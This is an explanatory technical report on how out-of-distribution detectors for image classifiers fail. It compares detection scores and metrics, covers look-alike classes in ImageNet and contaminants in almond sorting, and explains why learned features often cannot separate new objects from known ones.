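# Typical failures of out-of-distribution detectors

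## What an out-of-distribution detector does and the two ways it can be wrong

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector judges whether an input is the kind of data a machine-learning model was trained on. Inputs of that kind are in-distribution (ID), and the rest are OOD. Engineers attach the detector to a trained model, most often an image classifier, to screen each input before anyone relies on the model's output. If the detector accepts the input, the system uses the model's prediction. If it rejects the input, the system can call in a person or switch to a more cautious procedure. The detector can be wrong by accepting an OOD input or by rejecting an ID one.

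A classifier needs this help because its list of classes is fixed. For each input $x$ the network computes a set of numbers, the features, and from them one score per class, the logits $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

A standard classifier has no output for "none of these". If a cat-and-dog classifier receives a photograph of an aeroplane, it must still divide its probability between cat and dog. It can strongly favour one of them, because the exponential in the softmax function turns a modest lead in one logit into a large lead in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its top digit an average probability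 of 91%. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) give a medical example in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. A model trained to recognise certain skin lesions may, in a clinic, receive pictures of some other skin condition or of skin with no lesion.

A detector consists of a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$. It accepts $x$ if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and rejects it otherwise. Papers differ on the direction of the score; here a higher score means a more familiar input. The designer usually has no sample of the foreign inputs the detector will face, and so must set the threshold from ID data alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives a procedure for scores that measure distance from the training data. The designer computes the distance for each of $n$ reference inputs, sorts the distances from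 small to large, picks a tolerable rate $\alpha$ of wrong rejections, and places the threshold at the $n(1-\alpha)$-th distance. With 10,000 reference inputs and a rate of 5%, the threshold is the 9,500th distance, and the detector rejects anything farther out. The designer therefore knows in advance roughly how many familiar inputs the detector will reject, but not how many foreign inputs it will accept, since that depends on data the designer has not seen.

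### The main scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's highest class probability:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p(k \mid x)$$

MSP rests on the intuition that a classifier tends to spread its probability more widely across classes when an input is unlike its training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in the paper that, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". In their noise experiment, a probability of 91% for pure noise was useless as a measure of confidence, but the baseline worked because most real digits scored higher and detection requires only that difference.

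The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, adds up the evidence for all the classes. In its plainest form, without a temperature setting, it is

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k} e^{z_k(x)}$$

The energy score improves on MSP by keeping the overall size of the logits, which softmax divides out. Adding 5 to every logit raises the energy score by 5 but leaves MSP unchanged. The logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score, and since both tend to be high for familiar inputs, the subtraction discards useful information. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, bird and truck. They gave the network one CIFAR-10 image and one photograph of a house number from the SVHN collection. MSP was 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 image and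 0.99 for the house number, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

Other scores use the features instead of the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the training features scatter around their class averages. The score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input's features $\phi(x)$ to the nearest average:

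$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \; (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

An input counts as foreign if its features lie far from every class average, and a step in a direction in which the training features hardly vary counts for more than an equal step in a direction in which they vary a lot. The formula treats every class as a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the Gaussian assumption on real features and rejected it, so their score does without one. They scale the feature vector to length one, call the result $u$, measure its distance to every training example, and take the $k$-th smallest:

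$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert u - u_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $u_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training example. The CIFAR-10 experiments used $k = 50$. An input is familiar if at least $k$ training examples are close to it.

All four scores borrow from a network that learned only to tell the known classes apart, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that they therefore measure something other than whether an input is foreign. The remaining two scores need a model of the inputs themselves. A generative model assigns each input a probability density $p_\theta(x)$, and the likelihood score is

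$$S_{\text{lik}}(x) = \log p_\theta(x)$$

on the idea that foreign inputs should be improbable under a model of the training data. Liu and colleagues call density a natural choice, and add that earlier research had found the estimates of deep generative models unreliable for this purpose. A reconstruction score instead asks a model to compress or repair the input and compares the rebuilt version $\hat{x}$ with the original:

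$$S_{\text{rec}}(x) = -\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

The squared difference is the reconstruction error. A model that has practised on ID inputs should rebuild those well and others badly.

### What counts as out of distribution

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports finding no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and gives one. In essence, a distribution is OOD if it puts its probability where the training distribution has almost none. By this definition, a photograph of a car is clearly OOD for a classifier of animals. The definition is less helpful for a single odd image because, as Li and colleagues point out, an outlier may come from a sparse region of the training distribution without any distribution shift.

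In practice, researchers sort distribution shifts by kind. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images, $P(x)$, that leaves the relation between image and label, $P(y \mid x)$, unchanged. For example, a sketch of a dog still has the label "dog". Semantic shift is a change in what the images show, where the test and training sets share no classes.

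Researchers agree that semantic shift counts as OOD, but they disagree about covariate shift. Two papers from 2026 both use the standard ImageNet collection, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, as ID data. Both also use ImageNet-C, which contains artificially corrupted ImageNet images, and ImageNet-R, which shows some ImageNet classes in other forms, such as drawings and sculptures. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists these two collections among the OOD data that a detector should reject. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) includes them on the ID side, in what researchers call a full-spectrum test. Rejecting a blurred photograph of a dog is therefore correct in the first paper's test and an error in the second's. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark of face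 images, contains one test of each type.

Semantic shift also varies in degree. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the ID classes, and far OOD inputs do not. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues classify datasets by content, counting other photographs of specific objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. They could not do this with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they measured how well the detectors available in 2023 did on each dataset and labeled the hard ones near. Detectors therefore do worse on near OOD inputs for ImageNet partly because of how those datasets were chosen.

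Researchers disagree more deeply about what the detector is for. Yang and colleagues distinguish new-class detection, in which an input is OOD if it shows no class from the training set, from failure detection, in which an input is OOD if the classifier gets it wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue for failure detection, which they call "out-of-model-scope" detection. They reason that safety depends on whether the prediction is right, which anyone with labelled data can check without deciding where a distribution ends. They illustrate this with CIFAR-10 photographs at increasing brightness. At the second level, the network's accuracy has fallen by about 13%, but more than 80% of its predictions are still correct. They see no principled way to decide whether those images are OOD, and a monitor that rejects them all discards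 mostly correct predictions.

The two definitions agree on new classes, where every label the classifier can give is wrong, and on known objects that it labels correctly. They conflict on known objects that it labels wrongly, which a new-class detector should accept and a failure detector should reject. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, by Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), a common image network, ResNet-50, labelled 74.2% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, so an ideal failure detector would reject the other 25.8%. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs rejects only 5% of these pictures. Even if all of those were mislabelled, the detector would still accept at least four in five of the network's mistakes. A new-class benchmark counts each of these acceptances as correct.

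Guille-Escuret and colleagues score some of their tests both ways, once for finding any shifted image and once for finding only the errors that the shift causes. The choice affects which detectors look good. Yang and colleagues report that newer methods that beat MSP on new-class benchmarks do no better than MSP at failure detection, and sometimes do worse. A drawback of the failure definition is that retraining the classifier changes which inputs count as OOD. New-class detection is also useful for collecting examples of unfamiliar categories to teach the model. Most benchmarks use the new-class definition, and so does this report, except where a source defines OOD differently.

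### Measuring the two errors

A missed OOD input is an OOD input that the detector accepts, and a false alarm is an ID input that it rejects. This report uses these terms throughout because they are less likely to be misread than the usual statistical ones.

Researchers mostly report two numbers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%, and no particular threshold is involved. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. A false positive here is an OOD input that the detector missed.

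Papers disagree about which class is "positive", and this changes what FPR95 measures. Liu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and many others treat ID as the positive class, which gives the definition above. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD as positive. Their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, which is the other error at a different threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in the literature, and some papers that do not state which they use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, mixes the two by defining the metric as the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID and then describing it as a measure of "false alarms". AUROC does not depend on the convention, because reversing both the positive class and the sign of the score leaves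 it unchanged.

Suppose, for example, that ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that their means are 0 and −2. A threshold of −1.645 flags 5% of ID inputs. This threshold is 0.355 above the OOD mean, so about 36% of OOD inputs score above it and are missed. AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The difference between their scores has mean 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so AUROC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) \approx 92\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel call anything above 90% "excellent" on a rough scale that they describe as debatable, yet this detector misses more than a third of OOD inputs. Raising the threshold to −1 reduces missed OOD inputs to 16% but increases false alarms to 16%.

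Both versions of FPR95 are 36% here because the two curves have the same width. If the standard deviation of the OOD scores doubles, the two versions give different results for the same detector and data. FPR95 is 43% with ID as positive and 90% with OOD as positive. The second figure is higher because the threshold has to rise to 1.29 to catch 95% of the more spread-out OOD scores, and most ID inputs score below that.

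Published results show the same gap between AUROC and misses. In each row of the table, the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 and the OOD inputs are SVHN house numbers. ODIN refines MSP by rescaling the logits and slightly altering the input. Lee and colleagues report the share of OOD inputs caught (32.47%), so the table gives the remainder as the share missed.

| Source | Network | Score | AUROC (%) | OOD inputs missed at the 95% threshold (%) |
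|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | WideResNet | MSP | 91.89 | 48.49 |
| Liu and colleagues | WideResNet | Energy | 90.96 | 35.59 |
| Sun and colleagues | ResNet-18 | MSP | 91.25 | 59.66 |
| Lee and colleagues | ResNet-34 | MSP | 89.88 | 67.53 |
| Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | DenseNet | ODIN | 89.90 | 50.92 |

AUROC varies little, from just under 90% to just under 92%, while the share of missed inputs varies from 36% to 68%. In the results of Liu and colleagues, the energy score has the lower AUROC but far fewer misses. AUROC summarises performance across every possible threshold, including many that nobody would choose, whereas a detector in use has only one.

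How often a detector misses OOD inputs depends at least as much on the kind of input as on the score. Sun and colleagues found that, on their CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis score missed 9% of the house numbers and 84% of the images from Places365, a collection of scenes. The energy score missed 54% of the house numbers and 43% of the scenes. An average over several collections can hide such differences.

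False alarms get much less attention because FPR95 fixes their rate in advance. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN at one threshold against three OOD collections. It missed 4% of the first, 11% of the second and 51% of the third, which consists of house numbers. The false-alarm rate was 5% each time because it depends only on the ID scores. When they used a separate OOD collection to help choose the threshold, misses on house numbers fell to 17%, but false alarms rose to nearly 20%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each error is and how often OOD inputs arrive, and neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects these factors.

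The 5% is also an average over the whole ID test set, so the rate can be much higher for some inputs than for others. Suppose that one class supplies 2% of the ID inputs and the detector rejects every one of them. If it rejects 3.1% of everything else, the average is still about 5%. Uneven scores are not unusual. *TriScore* (2026) reports that some classes receive systematically larger logits than others on ID data, even when the evidence for the particular image is no stronger. A single threshold on the energy score then rejects inputs from the classes with small logits most often. The 5% rate also holds only for inputs like those used to set the threshold. If the designer used clear photographs, the false-alarm rate for blurred ones may differ.

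## New classes that closely resemble known ones

Objects from a new class that resembles a known one are among the hardest OOD inputs to detect. For example, ImageNet's 1,000 classes include the lynx but not the black-footed cat. Given a photograph of a black-footed cat, a classifier is likely to produce a large logit for "lynx" and features close to those of real lynxes. Detectors that use MSP, the energy score or distance scores will therefore tend to accept the photograph as in-distribution.

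Measuring this failure requires images that look like a known class but certainly do not belong to it, so someone has to be able to tell the two apart. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for such images in ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 photographs that the most popular large benchmarks use as ID data. They found 655 that show nothing from the 1,000 classes and instead depict 522 other kinds of things.

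### Foreign images inside ImageNet

The foreign images got in because of how ImageNet's makers checked their labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the original annotators saw each image with one proposed label and only had to confirm it, rather than choose from the full list of classes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, add that the label typically came from the search query that retrieved the image. Someone who has never heard of the tayra, a South American relative of the weasel, could easily confirm "weasel" for a photo of a tayra.

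Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. The annotators could also mark an image as "uncertain" or as showing no ImageNet class. The 2,597 images left without a class became the candidates for Fi-ImageNet-1k.

Rozumnyi and colleagues gave their own annotators five kinds of evidence about each candidate. The first was the answer from GPT-5.4, a language model that also accepts images, which either picked one of the 1,000 classes or named something else. The second was a reverse image search, which sometimes found the original photograph and its source. The third was the old label, which showed what someone had once taken the object for. The other two were lists of classes. One list gave the ImageNet classes closest to the image according to a vision-language model, which matches pictures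 with text. The other gave the classes to which Volkov's team had often moved other images with the same old label. One candidate, labeled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. The annotators had to compare it with the classes on both lists before they could call it OOD.

Two annotators judged every image independently. They could call it OOD only if no object of any ImageNet class was visible anywhere in it, and they then had to propose the correct name. Otherwise they marked it as ID or ambiguous. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them. If the three could not reach a consensus, the image counted as ambiguous and was excluded from the tests.

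| Earlier mark | Candidates | OOD | ID | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 (43.2%) | 197 (41.6%) | 72 (15.2%) |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 (21.2%) | 765 (36.0%) | 908 (42.8%) |
| All | 2,597 | 655 (25.2%) | 962 (37.0%) | 980 (37.7%) |

Even trained annotators often misjudged which images were out of distribution (OOD). Of the 474 images they marked as showing no ImageNet class, 197 (about 42%) did show one. On an OOD test set made of all 474 images, a perfect detector would have appeared to miss at least those 197.

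The annotators marked 358 of the final 655 images (55%) as showing something closely related to the old label, such as another breed, a species of the same genus or a nearly identical instrument. The set includes a concert tuba labelled "French horn" and a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". Other images are more loosely related to their label, such as a cloud-filled sky labelled "wool" or a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb". The Denison barb looks little like an electric ray, but it may have been given that label because aquarium shops also sell it as the torpedo barb, and "torpedo" is another word for the electric ray.

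### How often detectors miss them

Rozumnyi and colleagues paired eight image classifiers with 21 detectors, including MSP, the energy score, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours. For ID data they used the 48,365 validation images left after removing the OOD and ambiguous ones. The best pair combined DINOv3-7B, a very large network that learned its features from unlabelled images, with a refined version of the Mahalanobis score. Its FPR95 was 64.4%, which means it missed about 422 of the 655 OOD images. For ResNet-50, the best detector missed 80.2%, compared with 95% for random scoring. They then tried 22 more classifiers, and none got below 64.4%.

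The next table compares these results with those on four older collections. NINCO is a hand-selected set of difficult OOD images. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), SSB-Hard contains classes similar in meaning to the 1,000 known ones, taken from ImageNet-21k, ImageNet's much larger parent collection. ImageNet-OOD, the test set of Yang and colleagues, also takes its images from ImageNet-21k. Each figure is the FPR95, in percent, of the best of the 21 detectors for that network and collection.

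| OOD images | ResNet-50 | DINOv3-7B | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 31.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| NINCO | 59.4 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1 | 38.4 | 18.8 |
| SSB-Hard | 73.1 | 51.4 | 33.1 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers, missed 65.0% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images with the best detector, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. The gap is much smaller for ResNet-50, an older network that does badly on all the difficult collections. Replacing ResNet-50 with EVA02-L lowers the miss rate by more than 42 percentage points on NINCO but by only 15 on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

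Some of the improvement on the older tests may come from familiarity with similar images. EVA02-L trained on ImageNet-21k before its final training on the 1,000 classes. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) warn in *ICONIC-444* that networks trained this way may already have seen images similar to those in ImageNet-OOD, which would make their detection results look too good. Training on ImageNet-21k also helps a little on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared seven pairs of matching networks, one trained on ImageNet-21k and one not, and found that the one with this training missed fewer images in every pair, by 4.7 points on average.

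With 655 images, sampling error can move an FPR95 by up to 3.9 points in either direction, which is small compared with the gap between Fi-ImageNet-1k and NINCO. However, for each of the eight networks, the two best detectors differ by less than 3 points, so the test does not establish which detector is best for look-alikes. The figures are also somewhat optimistic because they use the best of 21 detectors, chosen after seeing the results, whereas an engineer has to choose one before the foreign inputs arrive.

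### Why images that once fooled people are hard

A person checking for a particular ImageNet class mistakenly accepted each of these images, so few of them look obviously foreign. The images also come from the same collection process as the ID data. Other benchmarks take their OOD images from other sources, and Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that a detector can exploit differences in style or resolution without detecting that the object is new. Those differences help a detector much less on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

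*From ImageNet to Image Classification* notes that the same procedure produced ImageNet's training and validation sets, so the classifiers may also have learned some of the same labeling mistakes. If the training data contain black-footed cats labeled "lynx", the network has learned to treat such cats as lynxes, and a detector that accepts another one is consistent with that training. Rozumnyi and colleagues do not measure how often this happens.

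The 64.4% figure comes from 655 images, 1.3% of the validation set, that were included because people had already got them wrong, so it does not estimate how often a detector would miss new classes in ordinary use. A wildlife camera, for example, will take easy pictures of a new species as well as hard ones. Animals make up 58% of the images, so the result may not carry over to a collection of machine parts. The set also leaves out the 980 candidates that the annotators could not resolve. Its images cover 522 kinds of thing, with too few of each to measure how well a detector handles any one of them.

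### Comparing an image with the names of other things

A vision-language model can compare a picture of a black-footed cat with any words, including "black-footed cat", whereas an ordinary classifier can compare it only with the classes it has learned. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, has one network for images and another for text, both trained on captioned images so that a picture and a fitting description produce similar vectors. To classify a picture, the user supplies a list of class names and chooses the one whose vector is most similar to the picture's.

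Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) turned this into a detector in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* by adding negative labels, which are names of things outside the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues use the same score. The text network converts each of the $K$ known names into a vector $t_c$ and each of the $M$ negative names into a vector $\hat{t}_m$, all of length one. To make the vectors less dependent on wording, they put each name into eight templates, such as "a photo of a lynx", and averaged the results. The image network converts the picture $x$ into a vector $h(x)$, also of length one.

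The product $h(x)^\top t$ is then the cosine similarity of picture and name. In CLIP, it is typically around 0.3 for a matching pair and 0.1 for a mismatch. To spread out these small differences, the method divides the similarity by a temperature $\tau = 0.01$ and takes the exponential:

$$a(x,t) = \exp\!\left(\frac{h(x)^\top t}{\tau}\right)$$

The score is the share of the total that falls on the known names:

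$$S_{\text{neg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{c=1}^{K} a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{c=1}^{K} a(x,t_c) + \sum_{m=1}^{M} a(x,\hat{t}_m)}$$

Suppose a picture of a black-footed cat has a similarity of 0.28 with "lynx", and the other known names are too dissimilar to matter. If the closest negative name is "hearth rug", with a similarity of 0.20, the share is $e^{28}/(e^{28}+e^{20})$, or 99.97%, and the detector accepts the picture. If the list also contains "black-footed cat", with a similarity of 0.31, the share falls to about 5% and the detector rejects it. The result depends on whether the list contains a suitable name.

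Jiang and colleagues took the names for their detector from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. They kept the 10,000 nouns and adjectives least similar to the known class names, because ID images might also match more similar words, which would cause false alarms. With CLIP, the detector reached an FPR95 of 25.4% on a standard ImageNet benchmark.

They explain the benefit of using so many unrelated words with a simplified model, in which an image matches each negative name independently with some small probability $p$. The number of matches among $M$ names then averages $Mp$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{Mp(1-p)}$. Suppose there are 10,000 names and $p$ is 2% for ID images. An ID image then matches 200 names on average, with a standard deviation of 14. If $p$ is 3% for an OOD image, it matches about 300, and counting matches separates the two almost perfectly. But a black-footed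 cat resembles randomly chosen nouns only slightly more than a lynx does. If its $p$ is 2.05%, it matches about 205 names, and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images misses about 90% of such cats.

The results on Fi-ImageNet-1k fit this reasoning. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight vision-language models. Without negative names, the best of seven other scores missed 77.8% of the images on average. With 5,000 names from WordNet, the average miss rate was 74.6%.

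They then asked GPT-5.4 for 20 things that are easily confused with each known class but belong to none of the known classes. For "German shepherd", they gave "Dutch shepherd" and "Bohemian shepherd" as examples. This produced about 19,600 names and reduced the mean FPR95 to 58.6%. All eight models did better with these names than with the dictionary, and SigLIP2-g did best, with an FPR95 of 51.3%. An older method that asks a language model for 500 outlier categories for the whole dataset, rather than for each class, averaged 70.2%. *NegAS* (2026), a method for detecting foreign objects within a scene, also has a language model write the names but then keeps those least similar to the known classes, which would tend to remove the kind of names that helped here.

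Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried using the 522 correct names of the foreign objects as the negative list. The mean FPR95 fell to 13.8%, and SigLIP2-g's was only 6.0%. Nobody could use this list in practice, because it requires knowing in advance which foreign objects will turn up. But the result shows that the models' vectors contain enough information to separate most of these images from the known classes, given the right names.

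Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude from the 45-point gap between 58.6% and 13.8% that the limiting factor is whether the list covers the right names. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the list of correct names also has no surplus ones. Names close to the known classes can also match ID images, which lowers those images' scores and forces the designer to lower the threshold. When they increased the number of siblings per class, misses on Fi-ImageNet-1k levelled off near 59% at 20 to 40 names and rose to 60.9% at about 74. Adding the 522 correct names to the list of siblings would show how much of the gap comes from missing names and how much from surplus ones.

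Classes that closely resemble known ones are a poor choice if the out-of-distribution inputs could be anything. The table gives the mean FPR95, in percent, for the eight models. The correct names for the iNaturalist plants are not available.

| OOD images | Dictionary | Near siblings | Both lists | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 13.8 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3 | 55.5 | 53.6 | 17.0 |
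| NINCO | 44.9 | 50.4 | 40.7 | 5.3 |
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2 | 40.4 | 5.2 | – |

Over the 13 other collections that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, the combined list averaged 46.8%, the dictionary 47.2% and the siblings alone 58.3%. An engineer who cannot predict which inputs will arrive would therefore do best with both lists, since combining them barely worsens results on look-alikes.

### Contaminants among almonds

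Look-alikes are also a problem in food sorting, where a missed OOD input can be a piece of glass among the nuts. Krumpl and colleagues photographed objects as they fell through a prototype sorting machine, and collected 3.1 million images in 444 classes. They ran one material through the machine at a time, so they could label each object by its source rather than its appearance. People checked 63,936 of the images and found something unexpected in 25. Wrong labels are therefore a much smaller concern than in ImageNet.

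In one of their tasks, the ID classes are seven almond products, including almond shell. Other foods count as near OOD, and non-food objects such as glass and stones count as far OOD. The best of 22 detectors was GRAM, which compares the correlations between features in several layers of the network with those on the training images. Averaged over four sorting tasks and two kinds of network, GRAM missed practically none of the pictures from unrelated collections such as ImageNet. It missed 36% of the near OOD images and 20% of the far ones. Krumpl and colleagues also picked out contaminants that were especially difficult for GRAM in the almond task, with a ResNet-18 as the classifier:

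| Contaminant | Type | Missed at the 95% threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rye flakes | Food | 93.4 |
| Wood pellet | Non-food | 90.6 |
| Blanched peanut | Food | 79.4 |
| Cigarette butt | Non-food | 57.6 |
| Glass shard | Non-food | 31.6 |

These are some of the worst cases, so they do not represent the typical contaminant. But an average miss rate of 20% is of little use to a food producer if the detector misses nearly every wood pellet. It would miss even more contaminants at the threshold that Krumpl and colleagues recommend for industry, which accepts 99% of the good product.

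The glass shards lay closest to almond shell in the network's feature space. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to similar overall shape, since the two otherwise look different. They find the confusions with rye flakes and peanuts understandable, but a person could easily tell a wood pellet or a cigarette butt from an almond. The network may have confused them because it had only learned to tell almond products apart, which may not require the features that distinguish an almond from a cigarette butt. An engineer therefore cannot find all the dangerous look-alikes by eye and has to run candidate contaminants through the detector.

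The vision-language model CLIP identified only 20.3% of the almond products correctly from their names, and 34.7% after Krumpl and colleagues tuned the wording. A detector that used CLIP's similarities to the known names missed 96.1% of the other foods and 98.7% of the non-food objects, slightly more than random scoring would. Krumpl and colleagues did not try negative names, such as "blanched peanut". These would help only if the model could match them to the right pictures, and public image collections contain few close-ups from inside a sorting machine.

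## A classifier that never learned what sets a new object apart

Li and colleagues demonstrated, in a much simpler setting, the kind of failure that may explain why the almond detector accepted wood pellets. They trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on three of CIFAR-10's ten classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), and it labelled 95% of test pictures from these classes correctly. When they then showed it pictures of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

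Training did not push the network to separate dogs from cats. For each picture $x$ with label $y$, training computes the penalty $-\log p(y \mid x)$ and adjusts the network to reduce it. The penalty for a cat is small once "cat" gets a much higher probability than "aeroplane" or "truck", and fur and four legs are enough for that. A feature that distinguishes a cat's muzzle from a dog's would barely reduce the penalty, because none of the training pictures shows a dog. The network could still have learned such a feature by chance, but it apparently did not. When Li and colleagues plotted the features along the two directions in which they varied most, the dogs almost entirely overlapped with the cats.

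Switching to another score does not solve this problem. If a dog and a cat have identical features, any score computed from the features is the same for both. This includes MSP and the energy score, since the network computes its logits from the features.

This failure can occur even when the new object doesn't look like a known one. Li and colleagues also trained LeNet-5, a very small network, to tell cars from trucks, and it confidently labelled dogs as trucks, with nearly the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks. A network needs few cues to separate two classes, and a picture of a dog can contain some of the cues for "truck".

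Both networks are small and were trained on very few classes. A network with broader training learns more features, and some of them also separate classes it wasn't trained on. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, fine-tuned a pretrained document model with one class of document left out, then used that class as OOD data. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 93.7% for memos, 91.4% for forms, 88.0% for résumés and 86.2% for scientific documents. In a similar experiment on newsgroup posts, the result for posts about Mac hardware was more like that for the dogs, with every detector scoring between 51% and 60%.

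Balachandran also warns that a low AUROC can come from a badly built test. In an earlier version of the document test, memos counted as OOD although the model had trained on them, and one detector scored 32.6%. After Balachandran retrained the model without the memos, the same detector scored 91.1%. This error cannot explain the result for dogs, because the three-class network had not trained on dogs.

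### How much the features could reveal

For larger networks, Li and colleagues tried to measure how much of the error comes from missing features. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and three OOD collections: ImageNet-OOD, the iNaturalist plants, and Textures, which contains close-ups of patterns and surfaces. For each pair they trained what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both ID and OOD features:

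$$S_{\text{oracle}}(x) = w^\top \phi(x) + b$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to separate the two groups as well as possible. Li and colleagues measured the oracle's AUROC on images it had not trained on. A real detector has no OOD examples to learn from, so they use the oracle's result to estimate the best that any detector could do with those features. They call one minus the oracle's AUROC irreducible error and attribute it to indistinguishable features. On ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups.

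Li and colleagues describe the oracle as a proxy, and a detector could outperform it. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can only divide the feature space with a flat boundary. If OOD features lie in the middle of a ring of ID classes, no flat boundary separates them, but a score based on distance to the nearest class might. The oracle also uses only the features just before the final layer. A detector such as GRAM, which uses several layers, may find information missing from those features. On the other hand, the oracle can exploit differences in style between two image collections, which would make the features look more informative about new classes than they are.

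Balachandran found a similar gap using a different signal: how a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off. In 19 tests on seven datasets, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels reached an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without those labels matched it. For the posts about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 88.2%. The signal contained information about the new class, but the detectors did not isolate it without labels.

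### Features that only add noise

Li and colleagues call this second problem irrelevant features. The Mahalanobis distance combines all directions in the feature space, although only a few may separate ID from OOD inputs. Suppose there is one known class, the features have $d$ independent directions, and each varies with standard deviation 1. The squared distance of an ID input from the class average then has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. Suppose also that OOD inputs differ only by a shift of 4 standard deviations in one direction. Their squared distance has mean $d + 16$ and variance $2d + 64$. With the normal approximation,

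$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{16}{\sqrt{4d + 64}}\right)$$

The detector's AUROC is about 64% when it uses all 512 directions and about 88% when it uses only 32, including the one that matters. The other 480 directions add only random variation, which hides most of the difference between new and familiar objects.

To measure this effect in real networks, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to ID and OOD features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This improved AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

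An engineer could not select directions this way, since both the directions and their number come from the OOD test data. Directions selected for one kind of OOD input also may not suit another. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and plants considerably worse. Two published refinements are meant to discount irrelevant directions using ID data alone. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to the average of all training data, and ViM combines features with logits. On ImageNet-OOD, both gave the transformers at most a negligible gain over the plain Mahalanobis distance, and sometimes did worse.

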